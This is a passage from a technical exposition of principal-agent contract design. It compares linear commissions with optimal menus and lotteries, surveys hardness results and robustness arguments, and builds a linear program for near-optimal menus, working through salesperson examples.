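For ρ = 50, the theorem uses 25 shares and the subtracted term is 2^(−24), or about 0.00000006. If the largest possible reward is a million dollars, the best of these shares earns at least a fiftieth of the optimum, minus six cents. A fiftieth is a poor guarantee, and a smaller ρ gives a better fraction but a larger subtracted term. The proof also shows that a principal who has no idea which types she faces can pick one of the I shares at random and earn on average at least (welfare − 2^(−I))/I.

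One gets a sharper and more practical result by considering all shares instead of a few. Let L be what the best linear contract earns. At any share α, the principal earns (1 − α)·R̄(α), so R̄(α) is at most L/(1 − α). It is also at most R̄(1), the average expected reward when the agent keeps everything. Adding up the smaller of these two limits over all shares from 0 to 1 gives

welfare ≤ L · (1 + ln(R̄(1)/L)).

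The largest possible loss therefore depends only on the margin, which is the welfare divided by R̄(1). The margin is the fraction of the output left after the agent's costs if he works efficiently.

| Margin | Largest possible ratio of welfare to the best linear contract |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 |
| 10% | 4.9 |
| 1% | 7.6 |
| 0.1% | 10.2 |

These limits hold for any number of types, actions and outcomes. Problems can come arbitrarily close to the limits if they have many closely spaced jobs that would each earn the principal the same amount under a linear contract. In the salesperson example, the margin is 5.6/8, or 70 per cent, and the ratio can be at most 2.1 but is actually 1.4. The margin is under 0.4 per cent in the example with four jobs and about 0.5 per cent in the one with ten types. A business with margins this low would probably not survive a small error in its cost estimates, whatever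 contract it used.

A loss of 2.7 is still substantial, and stronger guarantees need further assumptions. For example, *Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty* (2022) shows that if the principal is uncertain enough about the agent's type, linear contracts achieve a constant fraction of the optimum.

### Limits for linear contracts and for fast algorithms

The subtracted term in the two-part guarantee shrinks exponentially as ρ grows, and Castiglioni and colleagues show that it can't shrink faster than exponentially. For every ρ, they construct a problem with one known type and three outcomes in which every linear contract earns less than the optimum divided by ρ, minus 2^(−4ρ − 2). The agent has about 4ρ ways of working, which resemble the four jobs, except that the most productive one also produces a worthless outcome half the time, which reveals that the agent chose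 it. The principal can earn the entire welfare by paying only for that outcome, but a linear contract pays nothing for it. The exact rate remains open. For ρ = 50, the theorem subtracts 2^(−24), while the example only rules out subtracting 2^(−202) or less.

A nonlinear contract may earn the principal much more than a linear one, but finding a good one can be computationally hard. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that for any positive ε, it is NP-hard to find a single contract whose loss is at most of order T^(1 − ε), where T is the number of types. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can therefore guarantee a loss that grows noticeably more slowly than T.

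The proof uses the same hard problem as the result for deterministic menus, which is to find a large set of points in a network with no links between them. Each point again becomes a type. Each type has a marker, a worthless outcome that he produces half the time if he takes his best action. The principal can earn a relatively large amount from a type only by paying for his marker. But linked types can also produce each other's markers with cheaper and much less useful actions, so she can't earn that much from both. It is NP-hard to tell whether the largest set without links has at least T^(1 − ε) points or fewer than T^ε, and the principal's best utility differs by nearly the same factor between the two cases.

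This is much stronger than the 2020 result, which only ruled out getting within about 0.03 per cent of the optimum. *A Reduction from Multi-Parameter to Single-Parameter Bayesian Contract Design* (2024) extends it to types that differ only in their cost per unit of effort, and it is also NP-hard to guarantee a constant fraction of the best deterministic menu.

The best linear contract is easy to compute, and its loss is at most of order T, the number of types, if the number of actions is fixed or if the expected rewards or the costs stay within a fixed range. In those cases, no fast algorithm for finding a single contract can guarantee a loss that grows much more slowly with T. Castiglioni and colleagues take this to justify using linear contracts in practice.

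The justification is incomplete. The hard problems have utilities around 2^(−T), which quickly become negligible as the number of types grows, much as in the two-action example. When there are few types or few outcomes, the best single contract is easy to compute. The result also does not cover menus of lotteries, for which a polynomial-time algorithm gets within any ε of the supremum.

Castiglioni and colleagues address the objection about tiny amounts with a separate proof. They show that it is NP-hard to find a single contract with a two-part guarantee whose subtracted term shrinks faster than exponentially in ρ. The proof uses a labelling problem instead of reusing the network problem, because utilities that shrink with T would be too small to matter next to the subtracted term. In the labelling problem, each point of a network gets one label from a fixed list, and each link accepts only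 certain pairs of labels. It is NP-hard to tell whether some labelling satisfies every link or none satisfies more than a small fraction of them.

In the contract problem, each link becomes a type, and the principal labels a point by choosing which of its outcomes to pay for. If the labels at both ends of a link are compatible, the agent of that type takes a productive action. Otherwise he takes a poor one, or she must pay him nearly all of what he produces. Her utility now depends on ρ, not on the number of types. The same construction shows that finding a contract within any given constant factor of the optimum is NP-hard, even with a number of actions that is fixed for each factor but grows with it.

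### Judging a particular problem

A designer who has the data for a specific problem can compute the best linear contract and compare its profit with the welfare, instead of relying on these worst cases. If the ratio is close to 1, no other offer can earn much more.

If the ratio is large, the next step is to compute the type-aware value, which is often a tighter limit than the welfare. This takes one small linear program for each pair of type and action, or 500 programs for 100 types and five actions.

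The salesperson example and its two variations with letters of thanks show how informative these comparisons are.

| Version | Best linear contract | Best offer of any kind | Type-aware value | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No letters | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Both types get letters 1% of the time if they work | 4.0 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Low-cost type gets them 1% of the time, high-cost type 3% | 4.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

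Without letters, comparing a commission with the type-aware value shows that the company loses at most a factor of 1.2. The general limit for two types with two actions and different costs is 3. The company loses nothing by offering a commission, because no other offer would earn it more. The bound of 1.2 is higher than the true loss because the type-aware value assumes that the company knows the type, and no offer can replace that knowledge.

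The two versions with letters have the same upper limits but different actual losses. The best offer earns the company 1.1 times as much as a commission in one version and 1.4 times as much in the other. A large gap between the linear contract and the type-aware value is therefore a reason to look for a better offer, but it doesn't prove that one exists. To find out, the company can use the exact methods for few types or few outcomes, or the upper limit from a near-optimal menu of lotteries.

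Before replacing a commission, the designer should also ask how well she knows the outcome probabilities. The type-aware value and the best offer depend on all of these probabilities, while the value of a linear contract depends only on the expected rewards. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* considers a principal who knows the agent's type and the cost and expected reward of each action, but not how the outcomes are distributed around those averages. If there are at least three outcomes and the smallest reward is zero, the best linear contract gives her the highest worst-case utility over all distributions with those averages. Any contract that does better under one of these distributions does no better than the linear one under another. In the last row of the table, the company gains 1.6 by paying 120 per letter, but this payment only just covers each type's cost, so an agent would stop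 working if he got letters even slightly less often than the company thinks.

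## When types differ only in their cost of effort

In the general model, types can differ in every cost and every outcome probability. The hardness proofs described so far use this freedom to give each type his own actions and revealing outcomes. This section considers types that differ in only one number, the cost of a unit of effort. Reducing many private numbers to one often makes a hard auction design problem easy. In contract design, this restriction strengthens the case for linear contracts, but it makes the best single contract or menu easier to compute only in some cases.

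### One number per agent

In the single-parameter model, action a takes γ(a) units of effort and leads to the outcomes with probabilities F(a), whoever takes it. An agent's type θ is his cost per unit of effort, so action a costs him θ·γ(a). The salesperson example has this form, since working takes one unit of effort and the two types are 1.2 and 3.6.

Alon, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen study menus of contracts in this model in *Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort* (2021). Their example is a brand that hires an influencer to promote it on social media. The brand can't see how much effort goes into a post, and effort costs some influencers more than others. They also assume that an agent who makes no effort always produces one particular worthless outcome, which no other action can produce. The principal can therefore tell whether the agent made any effort, unlike the company in the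 salesperson example, where a shirker sometimes makes a sale.

The model contains two classic problems as special cases. With a single type, the principal knows the agent's costs, and the model reduces to Grossman and Hart's hidden-action problem. If instead each action leads to its own outcome with certainty, the principal can tell from the outcome what the agent did, and only his cost is private. This is the earlier problem of a buyer who doesn't know her supplier's unit cost, and the procurement version of Myerson's 1981 theory of auctions. With two actions, the buyer only decides whether to buy.

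### Which actions a menu can get from which types

Suppose the principal wants each type θ to take some action x(θ). This assignment is implementable if some incentive-compatible menu leads every type to take his assigned action. Both classic problems have a simple test for implementability. In the procurement problem, an assignment is implementable exactly when it is monotone, meaning that a type with a higher cost never exerts more effort than a type with a lower cost. In the hidden-action problem, as described earlier, an action is implementable exactly when no mixture of the other actions produces the same outcome probabilities at a lower average cost.

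Alon and colleagues combine the two into one test, which uses deviation plans. For each true type θ, a deviation plan gives the probability λ(θ, θ′, k) that the agent reports type θ′ and takes action k. An assignment is implementable if and only if no deviation plan meets both of these conditions:

1. For every report θ′, the plan produces the same outcome probabilities as an honest agent of type θ′ would. In symbols, Σ λ(θ, θ′, k)·F(k) = F(x(θ′)), summed over all true types θ and actions k.
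2. The plan has a lower total cost than honesty. In symbols, Σ λ(θ, θ′, k)·θ·γ(k) < Σ θ·γ(x(θ)), where the first sum runs over all true types, reports and actions, and the second over all types.

Each type counts once in these sums, however likely he is.

Such a plan rules out an assignment because, under an incentive-compatible menu, no type can gain by following the plan. When these inequalities are summed over all types, the payments cancel, since by the first condition agents who follow the plan collect the same total expected pay as honest ones. The plan must then cost at least as much as honesty, which contradicts the second condition. The converse follows from linear-programming duality. Payments that implement the assignment solve a linear program whose dual variables are the λ. If no such payments exist, the dual has a solution that gives a plan with a lower total cost than honesty.

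The test also shows that every implementable assignment is monotone. If a higher-cost type were assigned a more demanding action than a lower-cost type, the two could swap reports and actions. The principal would see the same outcomes, and their total cost of effort would fall.

But monotonicity alone is not enough. In an example adapted from the paper, a sales visit ends in no order, a small order worth 10 or a large order worth 30.

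| Effort | Units | Chance of no order | Chance of a small order | Chance of a large order | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Medium | 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 20 |
| Heavy | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 30 |

The salesperson's cost per unit is 1 or 4, with equal probability. Suppose the company wants medium effort from both types. This assignment is monotone, and a company that knew the type could get medium effort from either. But no menu gets it from both:

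- Medium effort costs the high-cost type 8 more than light effort and produces a large order only half the time. His contract must therefore pay at least 16 more for a large order than for a small one.
- The two contracts must pay the same on average for medium effort, or both types would take the better one.
- Under the high-cost type's contract, heavy effort therefore pays at least 8 more than medium effort. It costs the low-cost type only 7 more, so he claims to have high costs and makes a heavy effort.

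In the corresponding deviation plan, the low-cost type makes a heavy effort and the high-cost type makes a light one. Each type reports low cost half the time and high cost the other half. After either report, the company sees small and large orders equally often, as it expects. The plan's total cost is 10 + 4 = 14, while honesty costs 3 + 12 = 15. This is another double deviation, which can also make the decoupling procedure fail.

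### Computing the best menu when there are few actions

For a given assignment, one linear program finds the cheapest payments that implement it or shows that none do. The principal only has to try the monotone assignments. In the sales example, 10 of the 16 assignments are monotone, and the table shows the most the company can earn from each.

| | High-cost type: none | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
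| **Low-cost type: none** | 0 | | | |
| **Light** | 4.5 | 6 | | |
| **Medium** | 8.5 | 10 | impossible | |
| **Heavy** | 8 | 11 | 9 | −26 |

The best menu earns 11. It pays the low-cost type 14 for a large order and the high-cost type 4 for a small one.

With T types and n actions, the number of monotone assignments grows like T^(n − 1). For 100 types and five actions, about 4.6 million assignments are monotone, out of a total that has 70 digits. Alon and colleagues can therefore find the best deterministic menu in polynomial time for any fixed number of actions, although each additional action multiplies the work by roughly T. With general types, even getting a constant fraction of the best deterministic menu's value is NP-hard for some fixed number of actions.

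If costs vary continuously, a monotone assignment is a step function with at most n − 1 jumps. Checking the incentives of the types at the two ends of each step is enough, so the time to test an assignment depends on the number of actions and outcomes, not on the number of types.

Another possible shortcut uses virtual cost, which is the agent's cost plus an allowance for information rent. The principal assigns each type the action that is best at that type's virtual cost, then checks whether the assignment is implementable. This provably works if costs are uniformly distributed from zero upwards and the highest-cost type is too expensive to employ.

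In this case, the virtual cost of type θ is 2θ. An agent who gets half the reward maximises R(a)/2 − θ·γ(a), where R(a) is the expected reward from action a and γ(a) is the effort it takes. The same action maximises R(a) − 2θ·γ(a), so a 50 per cent commission gets every type to take the action the principal wants. *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts* (Alon, Dütting and colleagues, 2023) shows that this commission is optimal among all menus, including menus of lotteries, provided that the highest-cost type makes no effort under it.

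The shortcut can fail for other distributions. The 2023 paper gives an example, similar to the sales visit, in which using virtual costs to choose effort would assign medium effort to every type with a cost between 1 and 4. No menu can achieve this, for the same reason as before.

Even in this simple model, the best menu can also be large. With only three outcomes, the number of different contracts in it can grow in proportion to the number of actions. The principal can also earn less from a more efficient agent. In another of the paper's examples, a moderate action is worth 1, takes half a unit of effort and produces a revealing outcome half the time. If the agent's cost per unit of effort is 1, the principal pays 1 for the revealing outcome and keeps 0.5 on average. Under the same contract, an agent with no cost of effort would take a more extreme action that is worth barely more but almost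 always produces the revealing outcome. The principal would then pay out nearly everything the agent produced. A small chance of meeting such an agent therefore lowers the principal's average profit.

### How uncertainty about the type helps linear contracts

In the single-parameter model with n actions, the best linear contract earns at least 1/n of what the best menu earns, however many types there are. With general types, the loss can also grow with the number of types. The main result of the 2023 paper is that the loss in the single-parameter model doesn't grow with the number of actions either if there is enough uncertainty about the type.

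To state the condition exactly, let W(θ) be the surplus from type θ, meaning the largest value of R(a) − θ·γ(a) over all actions. Let g be the density of types. The welfare from types between a and b is

Wel[a, b] = ∫ W(θ)·g(θ) dθ, with θ running from a to b.

If costs range from θ_min to θ_max, a problem has a (κ, η)-small tail when

Wel[κ, θ_max] ≥ η · Wel[θ_min, θ_max].

The tail consists of the types with costs below κ. The condition limits their contribution to a fraction 1 − η of the welfare.

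Now choose a share α and a fraction q, both between 0 and 1, and let θ_q be the cost that a fraction q of types don't exceed. If the problem has a (θ_q/α, η)-small tail, a linear contract with share α earns at least

(1 − α) · η · q · welfare.

The number of actions doesn't appear in this guarantee. Here is a short version of the proof, with κ = θ_q/α:

1. An agent with cost θ and share α maximises αR(a) − θ·γ(a), which is α times R(a) − (θ/α)·γ(a). He therefore acts like an agent with cost θ/α who keeps the whole reward.
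2. The expected reward from that action is at least the surplus W(θ/α), so the principal earns at least (1 − α)·W(θ/α) from type θ.
3. The surplus never rises with cost. She therefore earns at least (1 − α)·W(κ) from each type with a cost of at most θ_q, and these types have total probability q.
4. The types above κ contribute at most W(κ) to the welfare, because none of them has a larger surplus. By the small-tail condition, they contribute at least η times the welfare. Combining these bounds gives the guarantee.

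Alon and colleagues prove a sharper version. Suppose that, for every cost θ above κ, the probability of a cost below αθ is at least β times the probability of a cost below θ. Then β can replace q in the guarantee. This helps most when the density of types never rises with cost. In that case, if the types whose cost is less than three times the lowest contribute at most a third of the welfare, the best linear contract earns at least a ninth of the welfare. If the lowest cost is zero, it earns at least a quarter of the welfare and at least half of what the best menu earns.

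These fractions can be well below what a linear contract earns. Suppose a single job is worth 10 and needs one unit of effort, and the agent's cost for that unit is uniformly distributed between 1 and 10. The first guarantee is at most about 1/35 of the welfare, and the sharper one about a tenth. A 55 per cent commission earns the principal half of the welfare.

The condition concerns the whole problem because a spread-out distribution of costs is not enough. Suppose costs are uniform between 1 and 100, but the jobs are so unprofitable that only agents with costs very close to 1 produce any surplus. The other types are then irrelevant, and the principal is almost in the position of someone who knows the cost is 1. In an example of this kind, the loss again grows in proportion to n.

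### Why the guarantee fails for a known type

If every agent has a cost of exactly 1, then θ_q is 1 for every q, so the threshold θ_q/α is above 1 for every share α below 1. No agent's type lies above the threshold, so the welfare from types above it is zero, and the condition fails for every positive η.

In the previous section's example with four jobs, the principal knows that θ is 1, so she can pay exactly the cost of the largest job and keep 3.7, while no linear contract earns her more than 1. If costs vary, she can no longer match her payment exactly to the cost. In the table, the costs of the four jobs are multiplied by θ.

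| Distribution of θ | Welfare | Best linear contract | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 3.7 | 1 | 3.7 |
| 1 with probability 0.9, otherwise uniform between 0 and 2 | 28.5 | 13.0 | 2.2 |
| Uniform between 0 and 2 | 251.5 | 125.7 | 2.0 |

In the last row, no offer of any kind can earn more than 126.2, so the linear contract is almost optimal. With more jobs and even larger gaps between them, the ratio in the first row could grow without limit, but the ratio in the last row would stay near 2.

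The middle row is an instance of smoothed analysis, which studies how an algorithm or a contract performs on a worst case with a little random noise added. Alon and colleagues start from a known cost of 1 and, with probability ε, replace it with a cost drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. They show that the welfare is then at most 4(2 − ε)/ε times what the principal earns from the best linear contract. The lowest cost is now zero, so the small-tail condition holds with κ = 0 and η = 1. With α = 1/2, they only need to compare the probability of a cost of at most θ/2 with that of a cost of at most θ. The ratio of the first to the second is smallest at θ = 1, where it is ε/(2(2 − ε)).

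The bound is 76 for ε = 0.1, far above the 2.2 in the table, and 4 for ε = 1. We can infer less about small errors from this result than it may seem, because the noise extends down to zero cost. It adds agents who can do the largest job at very low cost, and the welfare in the example rises almost eightfold.

### Carroll's worst-case argument

Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, defends linear contracts without using a distribution of types. His principal knows some of the agent's possible actions, including their costs and outcome probabilities, but the agent may have others she doesn't know about. She judges a contract by the least it could earn her, whatever those other actions are. Both parties are risk neutral, and payments can't be negative. Carroll proves that a linear contract is then optimal among contracts that don't use lotteries.

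It is easy to work out what a linear contract guarantees. With a share α, the agent can secure

V(α) = the largest value of αR(a) − c(a) over the known actions.

He will take an unforeseen action only if it gives him at least this much. Since no action has a negative cost, his expected pay must be at least V(α) as well. The principal keeps (1 − α)/α times what she pays him, so her guaranteed profit is

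((1 − α)/α) · V(α).

If the agent's share is one third, for example, the principal keeps twice what she pays him. If the guarantee comes from a single known action with expected reward R and cost c, the best share is √(c/R), and the guaranteed profit is (√R − √c)².

Suppose the company knows that the salesperson can work at the low cost of 1.2 or shirk, but thinks he may have other options too. A commission of about 39 per cent gives the highest guaranteed profit, 3.0. In the worst case under this commission, he can make a sale 49 per cent of the time with no effort. A commission of 20 per cent would earn the company 6.4 if he had no other options, but it guarantees only 1.6.

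A nonlinear contract can't improve on the guarantee, and a graph of payments against rewards shows roughly why. An unforeseen action can mix outcomes, and so reach any average of points on the graph. The worst average for the principal lies on the upper edge of the region these averages fill, and some straight line through that point lies on or above all the payments. If the principal pays according to this line, the known actions become at least as attractive to the agent as before. The line also ties her profit to his pay, so she is guaranteed at least as much as before. Any fixed payment only costs her money, so she can drop it and be left with a linear contract.

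The restriction to contracts without lotteries matters because a lottery over two linear contracts guarantees the principal strictly more than the best single one. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) attributes this result to a 2023 paper by Ashwin Kambhampati, and adds that the advantage of lotteries can be arbitrarily large, even if the principal knows of only one action the agent can take besides doing nothing.

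The arguments for linear contracts start from very different knowledge.

| Argument | What the principal knows | What she doesn't know | What a linear contract achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tail | all actions and the distribution of costs per unit | the agent's own cost | a constant fraction of the welfare on average |
| Carroll | some of the actions | any other actions | the best guarantee without lotteries |
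| Known averages | the cost and expected reward of every action | the outcome probabilities around those averages | the best guarantee |

The last row is the result from *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* described in the previous section. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) studies a similar principal, who knows the average of a performance signal at each level of effort but not its distribution.

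A principal who has a trustworthy distribution of types gives up a lot by ignoring it. Suppose the company knows only that the salesperson can shirk as usual or work at a cost of at most 3.6. By Carroll's criterion, no contract without lotteries guarantees the company more than 2, which it gets by paying nothing. If the company knows that there are only two types, equally likely and with no other actions, it earns an average of 4.0 with a 20 per cent commission.

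### Turning general types into one-dimensional types

In 2021, Alon and colleagues left open whether a fast algorithm could find the best contract in the single-parameter model when there are many actions. *A Reduction from Multi-Parameter to Single-Parameter Bayesian Contract Design* proves that no such algorithm exists unless P = NP. It shows how to convert any problem with general types into one with one-dimensional types.

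The difficulty is that general types can have different actions, while in the single-parameter model every action is available to every type. The construction puts all the types' actions on one common list and scales them so that each type wants to take only his own. It numbers the original types from 1 to T and uses a very large number B and a very small ε.

| Original problem | Single-parameter problem |
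|---|---|
| Type k | An agent whose cost per unit of effort is B^k |
| Probability μ of type k | A probability proportional to μ·B^k |
| An action of type k with outcome probabilities F | The same action with probabilities F/B^k, and the rest of the probability on a new worthless outcome |
| Cost c of that action | (c + ε)/B^(2k) units of effort |

If type k takes one of his own actions, it costs him B^k·(c + ε)/B^(2k) = (c + ε)/B^k. His expected pay from the original outcomes is also divided by B^k, so he ranks his own actions as before. If he takes a lower-numbered type's action, its cost is at least B times as high relative to the pay. The small ε makes this true even of actions that were originally free. If he takes a higher-numbered type's action, the pay is at most about 1/B of what he could get from a similar action of his own. The larger probabilities of the higher-numbered types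 make up for their smaller rewards, so every type contributes to the principal's average in the same proportion as before.

The construction also adds one type with a very high cost of effort. The principal almost always faces this type, who makes no effort and always produces the new worthless outcome, so she can't afford to pay much for that outcome. The construction turns a problem with T types, n actions and m outcomes into one with T + 1 types, nT + 1 actions and m + 1 outcomes.

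The scaling doesn't separate the types perfectly, so an agent may still take an action meant for another type. Most of the proof deals with this by turning a contract for the new problem into one that is almost incentive compatible for the original problem, then repairing it at a small cost to the principal.

The reduction preserves approximation ratios. If a contract earns a fraction β of the optimum in the new problem, one can convert it into a contract that earns at least β − ξ of the optimum in the original, for any positive ξ. The conversion takes time polynomial in the size of the problem and in log(1/ξ). It works for single contracts and deterministic menus, and it converts an exact optimum of the new problem into an exact optimum of the original.

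The hardness results for single contracts and deterministic menus therefore carry over to the single-parameter model. They hold even if virtual cost rises steadily with cost, the condition that makes the procurement problem easy. These results are consistent with the fast algorithm for a fixed number of actions, because the reduction multiplies the number of actions by the number of types.

Even when types are one-dimensional, the best menu can earn on the order of n times as much as the best single contract. The gap can't be larger than that, because a linear contract already earns 1/n of what the best menu earns.

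The paper also shows that the difficulty disappears when payments can be negative and no action's outcome probabilities are a weighted combination of the other actions' probabilities, even if negative weights are allowed. A single contract then earns as much as the best menu of lotteries, and a polynomial-time algorithm finds it. It is an open question whether either condition is enough on its own.

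### An approximation scheme with an additive error

The reduction makes the amounts of money extremely small. With two equally likely types and ε = 0.01, B can be 1,024. The extra type then appears in all but about one in a billion cases, and a profit of 1 in the original problem becomes less than 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. A principal who cares about absolute amounts would therefore lose almost no profit by never paying the agent.

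Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli (2025), in *Single-dimensional Contract Design*, therefore look for a single contract whose expected profit is within ε of the supremum. For any fixed ε, they find one in time polynomial in the numbers of actions and outcomes. With general types, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this unless P = NP.

The method relies on the fact that agents with similar costs have similar incentives:

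1. Divide the range of costs from 0 to 1 into intervals of width δ, and replace all the types in an interval by its midpoint.
2. Find the best single contract for these few types by trying every assignment of actions to them.
3. Move every payment a fraction s of the way towards the principal's reward for that outcome.

Two agents in the same interval differ by at most δ in how they value one action over another, so an action that is best for the midpoint is within δ of the best for everyone in the interval. Without the third step, this small difference could still lead an agent to choose an action that is much worse for the principal. The third step gives each agent a share s of the principal's profit under the original contract. He will then switch only if the new action lowers that profit by at most δ/s, because his share of any larger loss would exceed δ. Giving up this share costs the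 principal at most s.

Applying the same argument to a nearly optimal contract for the original problem shows that little value is lost by simplifying the problem. The total loss is at most 2(δ/s + s), which equals 4√δ when s = √δ.

The guarantee assumes that the cost per unit of effort lies between 0 and 1, and that no action takes more than one unit of effort or has a reward above 1. The principal must also be able to find the probability that the cost lies in any given interval, but the distribution can be continuous, discrete or a mixture of both. The scaling is restrictive because, if a few types have enormous costs, all the amounts must be shrunk to fit, which makes an error of ε larger relative to the amounts at stake.

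The algorithm is also far from practical. By the bound above, an error of 0.1 requires 1,600 intervals. With five actions, there are then about 275 billion assignments to try, even counting only monotone ones. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that the running time can't also be polynomial in 1/ε unless P = NP. Their hard problems use costs and probabilities that shrink only polynomially with the size of the problem, so the profits at stake don't become negligible as fast as they do in the reduction.

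## Computing a near-optimal menu of lotteries

With many types, there are too many assignments of actions to types to try them all. If the principal allows lotteries, she can instead have each type randomize, for example by taking one action 40 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent. She can then find the best probabilities and payments together by solving a linear program.

Lotteries make the problem easier because the principal can mix them. Given two incentive-compatible menus of lotteries, she can ask the agent for his type and then toss a coin to decide which menu to apply. Honesty is best for the agent under both menus, so it is also best under the mixture, and she earns the average of what she would earn from each. The incentive-compatible menus of lotteries therefore form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member, so a menu that no small change can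 improve is the best one overall. This argument doesn't apply to deterministic menus, because a mixture of two of them is usually not deterministic.

### One contract for each type and action

For each type, one contract per action is enough, even though a lottery could spread its probability over infinitely many contracts. With 100 types and five actions, the whole menu needs at most 500 contracts.

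To prove this, start with any incentive-compatible menu and pick a type θ and an action a. Collect all the contracts in θ's lottery under which he takes action a. Replace them with their average, weighted by their probabilities, and give this average contract their total probability. The effects are as follows:

1. **The honest agent.** Under each old contract, action a was at least as good for θ as any other action. The agent's utility from a given action is linear in the payments, so a is also best under the average contract, and his expected utility is the same as before. If several actions tie, the principal still prefers a, because her utility is linear too.
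2. **The principal.** She gets the same action from θ with the same probability, for the same expected payment.
3. **A liar.** Another type who reports θ could choose a different action under each old contract, but he now has to choose one action for their average. His utility from a contract is the largest of several linear functions, which makes it convex in the payments. Jensen's inequality states that a convex function's value at an average is at most the average of its values. Lying therefore pays no more than before.

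Repeating this for every type and action gives a menu that is still incentive compatible and earns the principal just as much.

In the example with the low-cost and high-cost salespeople, suppose the low-cost type's lottery pays 4 or 8 per sale with equal probability. He works in both cases, so the company can pay him 6 for certain.

| | Pay of 4 | Pay of 8 | Average over the lottery | Pay of 6 for certain |
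|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost type's utility | 2.0 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Company's utility from him | 4.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| High-cost type's utility if he lies | 0.8 (shirks) | 2.8 (works) | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The principal can't merge contracts under which the type takes different actions. The ambitious salesperson in an earlier example works for 90 per sale but not for less. If the company replaced a one-in-three chance of 90 per sale with a guaranteed 30 per sale, he would never work.

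Castiglioni et al. and Gan et al. both prove this lemma. Gan et al. call their more general version the succinct revelation principle and note that it fails if the principal has only a fixed list of strategies. For example, a company that could pay only 4 or 8 per sale couldn't replace the two with their average, 6. The proof also needs a risk-neutral agent, but the principal can be risk averse, in which case averaging never hurts her and may help.

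### The problem in its original variables

The lemma leaves a finite number of unknowns. Let π(θ, a) be the probability that type θ's lottery selects the contract meant to get action a from him, and let p(θ, a) be that contract. The principal's problem is to maximise

Σ μ(θ) · π(θ, a) · F(θ, a)·(r − p(θ, a)), summed over all types θ and actions a.

The payments and probabilities can't be negative, and each type's probabilities must add up to 1. For every true type θ and every reported type θ′, the menu must also satisfy

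Σ_a π(θ, a)·[F(θ, a)·p(θ, a) − c(θ, a)] ≥ Σ_a π(θ′, a)·max_b [F(θ, b)·p(θ′, a) − c(θ, b)].

The left side is type θ's expected payoff if he reports honestly and takes the intended actions. The right side is his expected payoff if he reports θ′ and then takes his best action b under each contract. The maximum is inside the sum because he sees the contract before he acts. If θ′ = θ, the condition requires the intended action to be his best one under every contract that his lottery can select.

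The problem is difficult because multiplying π by p makes it non-convex. Suppose that, to stop some type from lying, the product of a probability and a payment can't exceed 20. A certain payment of 20 satisfies this condition, and so does a payment of 100 with probability 0.2. But averaging the two probabilities and the two payments gives a payment of 60 with probability 0.6, and the product is then 36. An algorithm that moves between acceptable solutions in these variables can therefore leave the acceptable set on the way, or get stuck at a solution that isn't the best.

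### Replacing the product with a new variable

Gan and colleagues remove the product by defining

z(θ, a) = π(θ, a)·p(θ, a).

Like p, z is a list of m numbers, one for each outcome. Each number is a payment multiplied by the probability that the contract applies. In the example above, both options have z = 20. Their average has probability 0.6 and z = 20, so its payment is 33.3. This average still satisfies the condition.

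The substitution changes each part of the problem as follows:

- **Objective.** Multiplying out π·F·(r − p) gives π·F·r − F·z. The principal therefore maximises Σ μ(θ)·[π(θ, a)·F(θ, a)·r − F(θ, a)·z(θ, a)], summed over all types and actions.
- **Utility from honesty.** The left side of the truth-telling condition becomes Σ_a [F(θ, a)·z(θ, a) − π(θ, a)·c(θ, a)].
- **Utility from lying.** Since π is never negative, it can move inside the maximum. The right side becomes Σ_a max_b [F(θ, b)·z(θ′, a) − π(θ′, a)·c(θ, b)].
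- **Probabilities and payments.** For every type, Σ_a π(θ, a) = 1. All the π and z must be at least zero.

Every term outside the maximum is now linear in π and z. The maximum is convex and is on the smaller side of the inequality, so any average of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable.

Castiglioni and colleagues had considered this substitution and rejected it. They had used it for a related problem in which the probability always appears multiplied by the other unknown. In contract design, the probability also appears without the payment, in the cost term π·c. Gan and colleagues handle this by keeping both π and z as unknowns, which works because c is a known number and π·c is therefore already linear.

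### From a convex program to a linear one

The only terms that aren't linear are the maxima. To replace them, introduce an auxiliary variable y(θ, θ′, a) for every true type, reported type and intended action, and require that

y(θ, θ′, a) ≥ F(θ, b)·z(θ′, a) − π(θ′, a)·c(θ, b) for every action b.

The truth-telling condition then becomes

Σ_a [F(θ, a)·z(θ, a) − π(θ, a)·c(θ, a)] ≥ Σ_a y(θ, θ′, a).

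Each y is at least as large as the maximum it replaces, so any solution to the new program also satisfies the old condition. Conversely, setting each y equal to the maximum it replaces turns any solution to the old program into a solution to the new one. The two programs therefore have the same solutions for π and z, and the new one is linear.

| | Number | 2 types, 2 actions, 2 outcomes | 100 types, 5 actions, 3 outcomes |
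|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities π | nT | 4 | 500 |
| Weighted payments z | nTm | 8 | 1,500 |
| Auxiliary variables y | nT² | 8 | 50,000 |
| **All variables** | nT(1 + m + T) | 20 | 52,000 |
| Truth-telling constraints | T² | 4 | 10,000 |
| Constraints on y | n²T² | 16 | 250,000 |
| Probabilities that add up to 1 | T | 2 | 100 |
| **All constraints** | T + T² + n²T² | 22 | 260,100 |

The counts leave out the requirement that π and z can't be negative. The program in the last column is large, but most of its constraints involve only five variables each.

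If every π had to be 0 or 1, with z = 0 wherever π = 0, the program would describe deterministic menus, whose optimum is NP-hard even to approximate. Allowing fractional values of π removes the need to search through the 0-or-1 assignments. With only one type, the constraints are those of Grossman and Hart's method multiplied by π, and this one program replaces the n programs that Dütting and colleagues describe.

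A designer can add further linear conditions, such as z ≤ H·π, which caps every payment at H. Gan and colleagues also allow convex conditions on a type's average contract, which is the sum of that type's z over all actions. A company could use one to limit the average amount it promises for a sale.

### Recovering the payments

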